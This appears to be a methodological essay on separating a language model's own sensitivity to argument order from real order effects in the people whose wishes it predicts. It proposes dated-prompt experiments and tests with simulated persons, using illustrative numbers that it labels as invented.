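Yudkowsky imagined an AI that might read a person's complete brain state. A language model would have to work from much less, such as a description of the person and a record of her opinions. Its predictions could depend on the order of the arguments because she might really reach different conclusions after hearing them in different orders, or because the model might be sensitive to their order in its prompt even if she is not.

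| | Her conclusion depends on order | Her conclusion does not depend on order |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is sensitive to order** | It reports disagreement, but perhaps the wrong amount | It reports disagreement that she doesn't have |
| **The model always gives one answer** | It hides disagreement that she does have | It reports no disagreement, correctly |

Under Yudkowsky's rules, false disagreement in a model's output makes the system hold back when it could safely have helped, while hidden disagreement makes the system act on one of several possible wishes as if it were the only one. The second error seems worse because nobody would notice it. Training for consistency makes this error more likely, since a model can learn to give steady verdicts just by becoming more decisive.

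Checking a model against people's present opinions would not reveal either error. The survey of moral dilemmas with added details suggested that a model that matches those opinions better can be worse at predicting how they would shift.

### Varying one source at a time

The experiments on moral advice can't separate the two sources, because the model read the reasons in the same order the user raised them. Researchers can separate them by giving dates in the prompt. For example, they could tell the model that Fred heard a reason for a policy on Monday and a reason against it on Tuesday, and ask whether he supported the policy on Wednesday. They would write one version that describes Monday first and another that describes Tuesday first. They would then swap the days Fred heard the two reasons and write both versions again.

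The numbers in this table are invented. They show the model's estimate of the chance that Fred supports the policy.

| | Text ends with the reason against | Text ends with the reason for |
|---|---|---|
| Fred heard the reason against last | 42% | 54% |
| Fred heard the reason for last | 58% | 70% |

The columns differ only in the layout of the prompt, so the 12-point difference between them is the model's own order effect. The rows differ in what happened to Fred, so the 16-point difference between them is the model's prediction about him. A researcher running an ordinary experiment, in which the text follows the order of events, would compare 42 with 70 percent and attribute all 28 points to the model's prediction about Fred.

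The next step is to test the model's 16-point estimate on real people. Researchers would give them the same two reasons on consecutive days, in random order, and compare the two groups. They would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 16-point difference. If the groups differed by only 5 points, the model would be overestimating people's sensitivity to order, even after the researchers had averaged out the model's own sensitivity. The comparison would show how much order matters on average but not which individuals it affects.

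Simulated people would avoid that limitation. The researchers could program one person to weigh every reason equally and another to move 30 percent of the way toward each new reason. With one equally strong reason on each side, swapping the order doesn't change the first person's final view but changes the second's by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model would read records of each person's past deliberations and predict their views after new reasons in both orders. An accurate model would predict no gap for the first person and a gap of 0.18 for the second. A model that is too sensitive to order would predict a gap for both, and one that is too consistent would predict no gap for either.

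This test varies the person and holds the model fixed. To vary the model instead, the researchers would give the same records to a model before and after consistency training. If the training removed the predicted gap for the second person, it would have made the model worse at extrapolation while raising its consistency score. Training with the dated prompts could avoid this by rewarding the model for giving the same answer when only the layout changes, and for matching real people's answers when the order of events changes.
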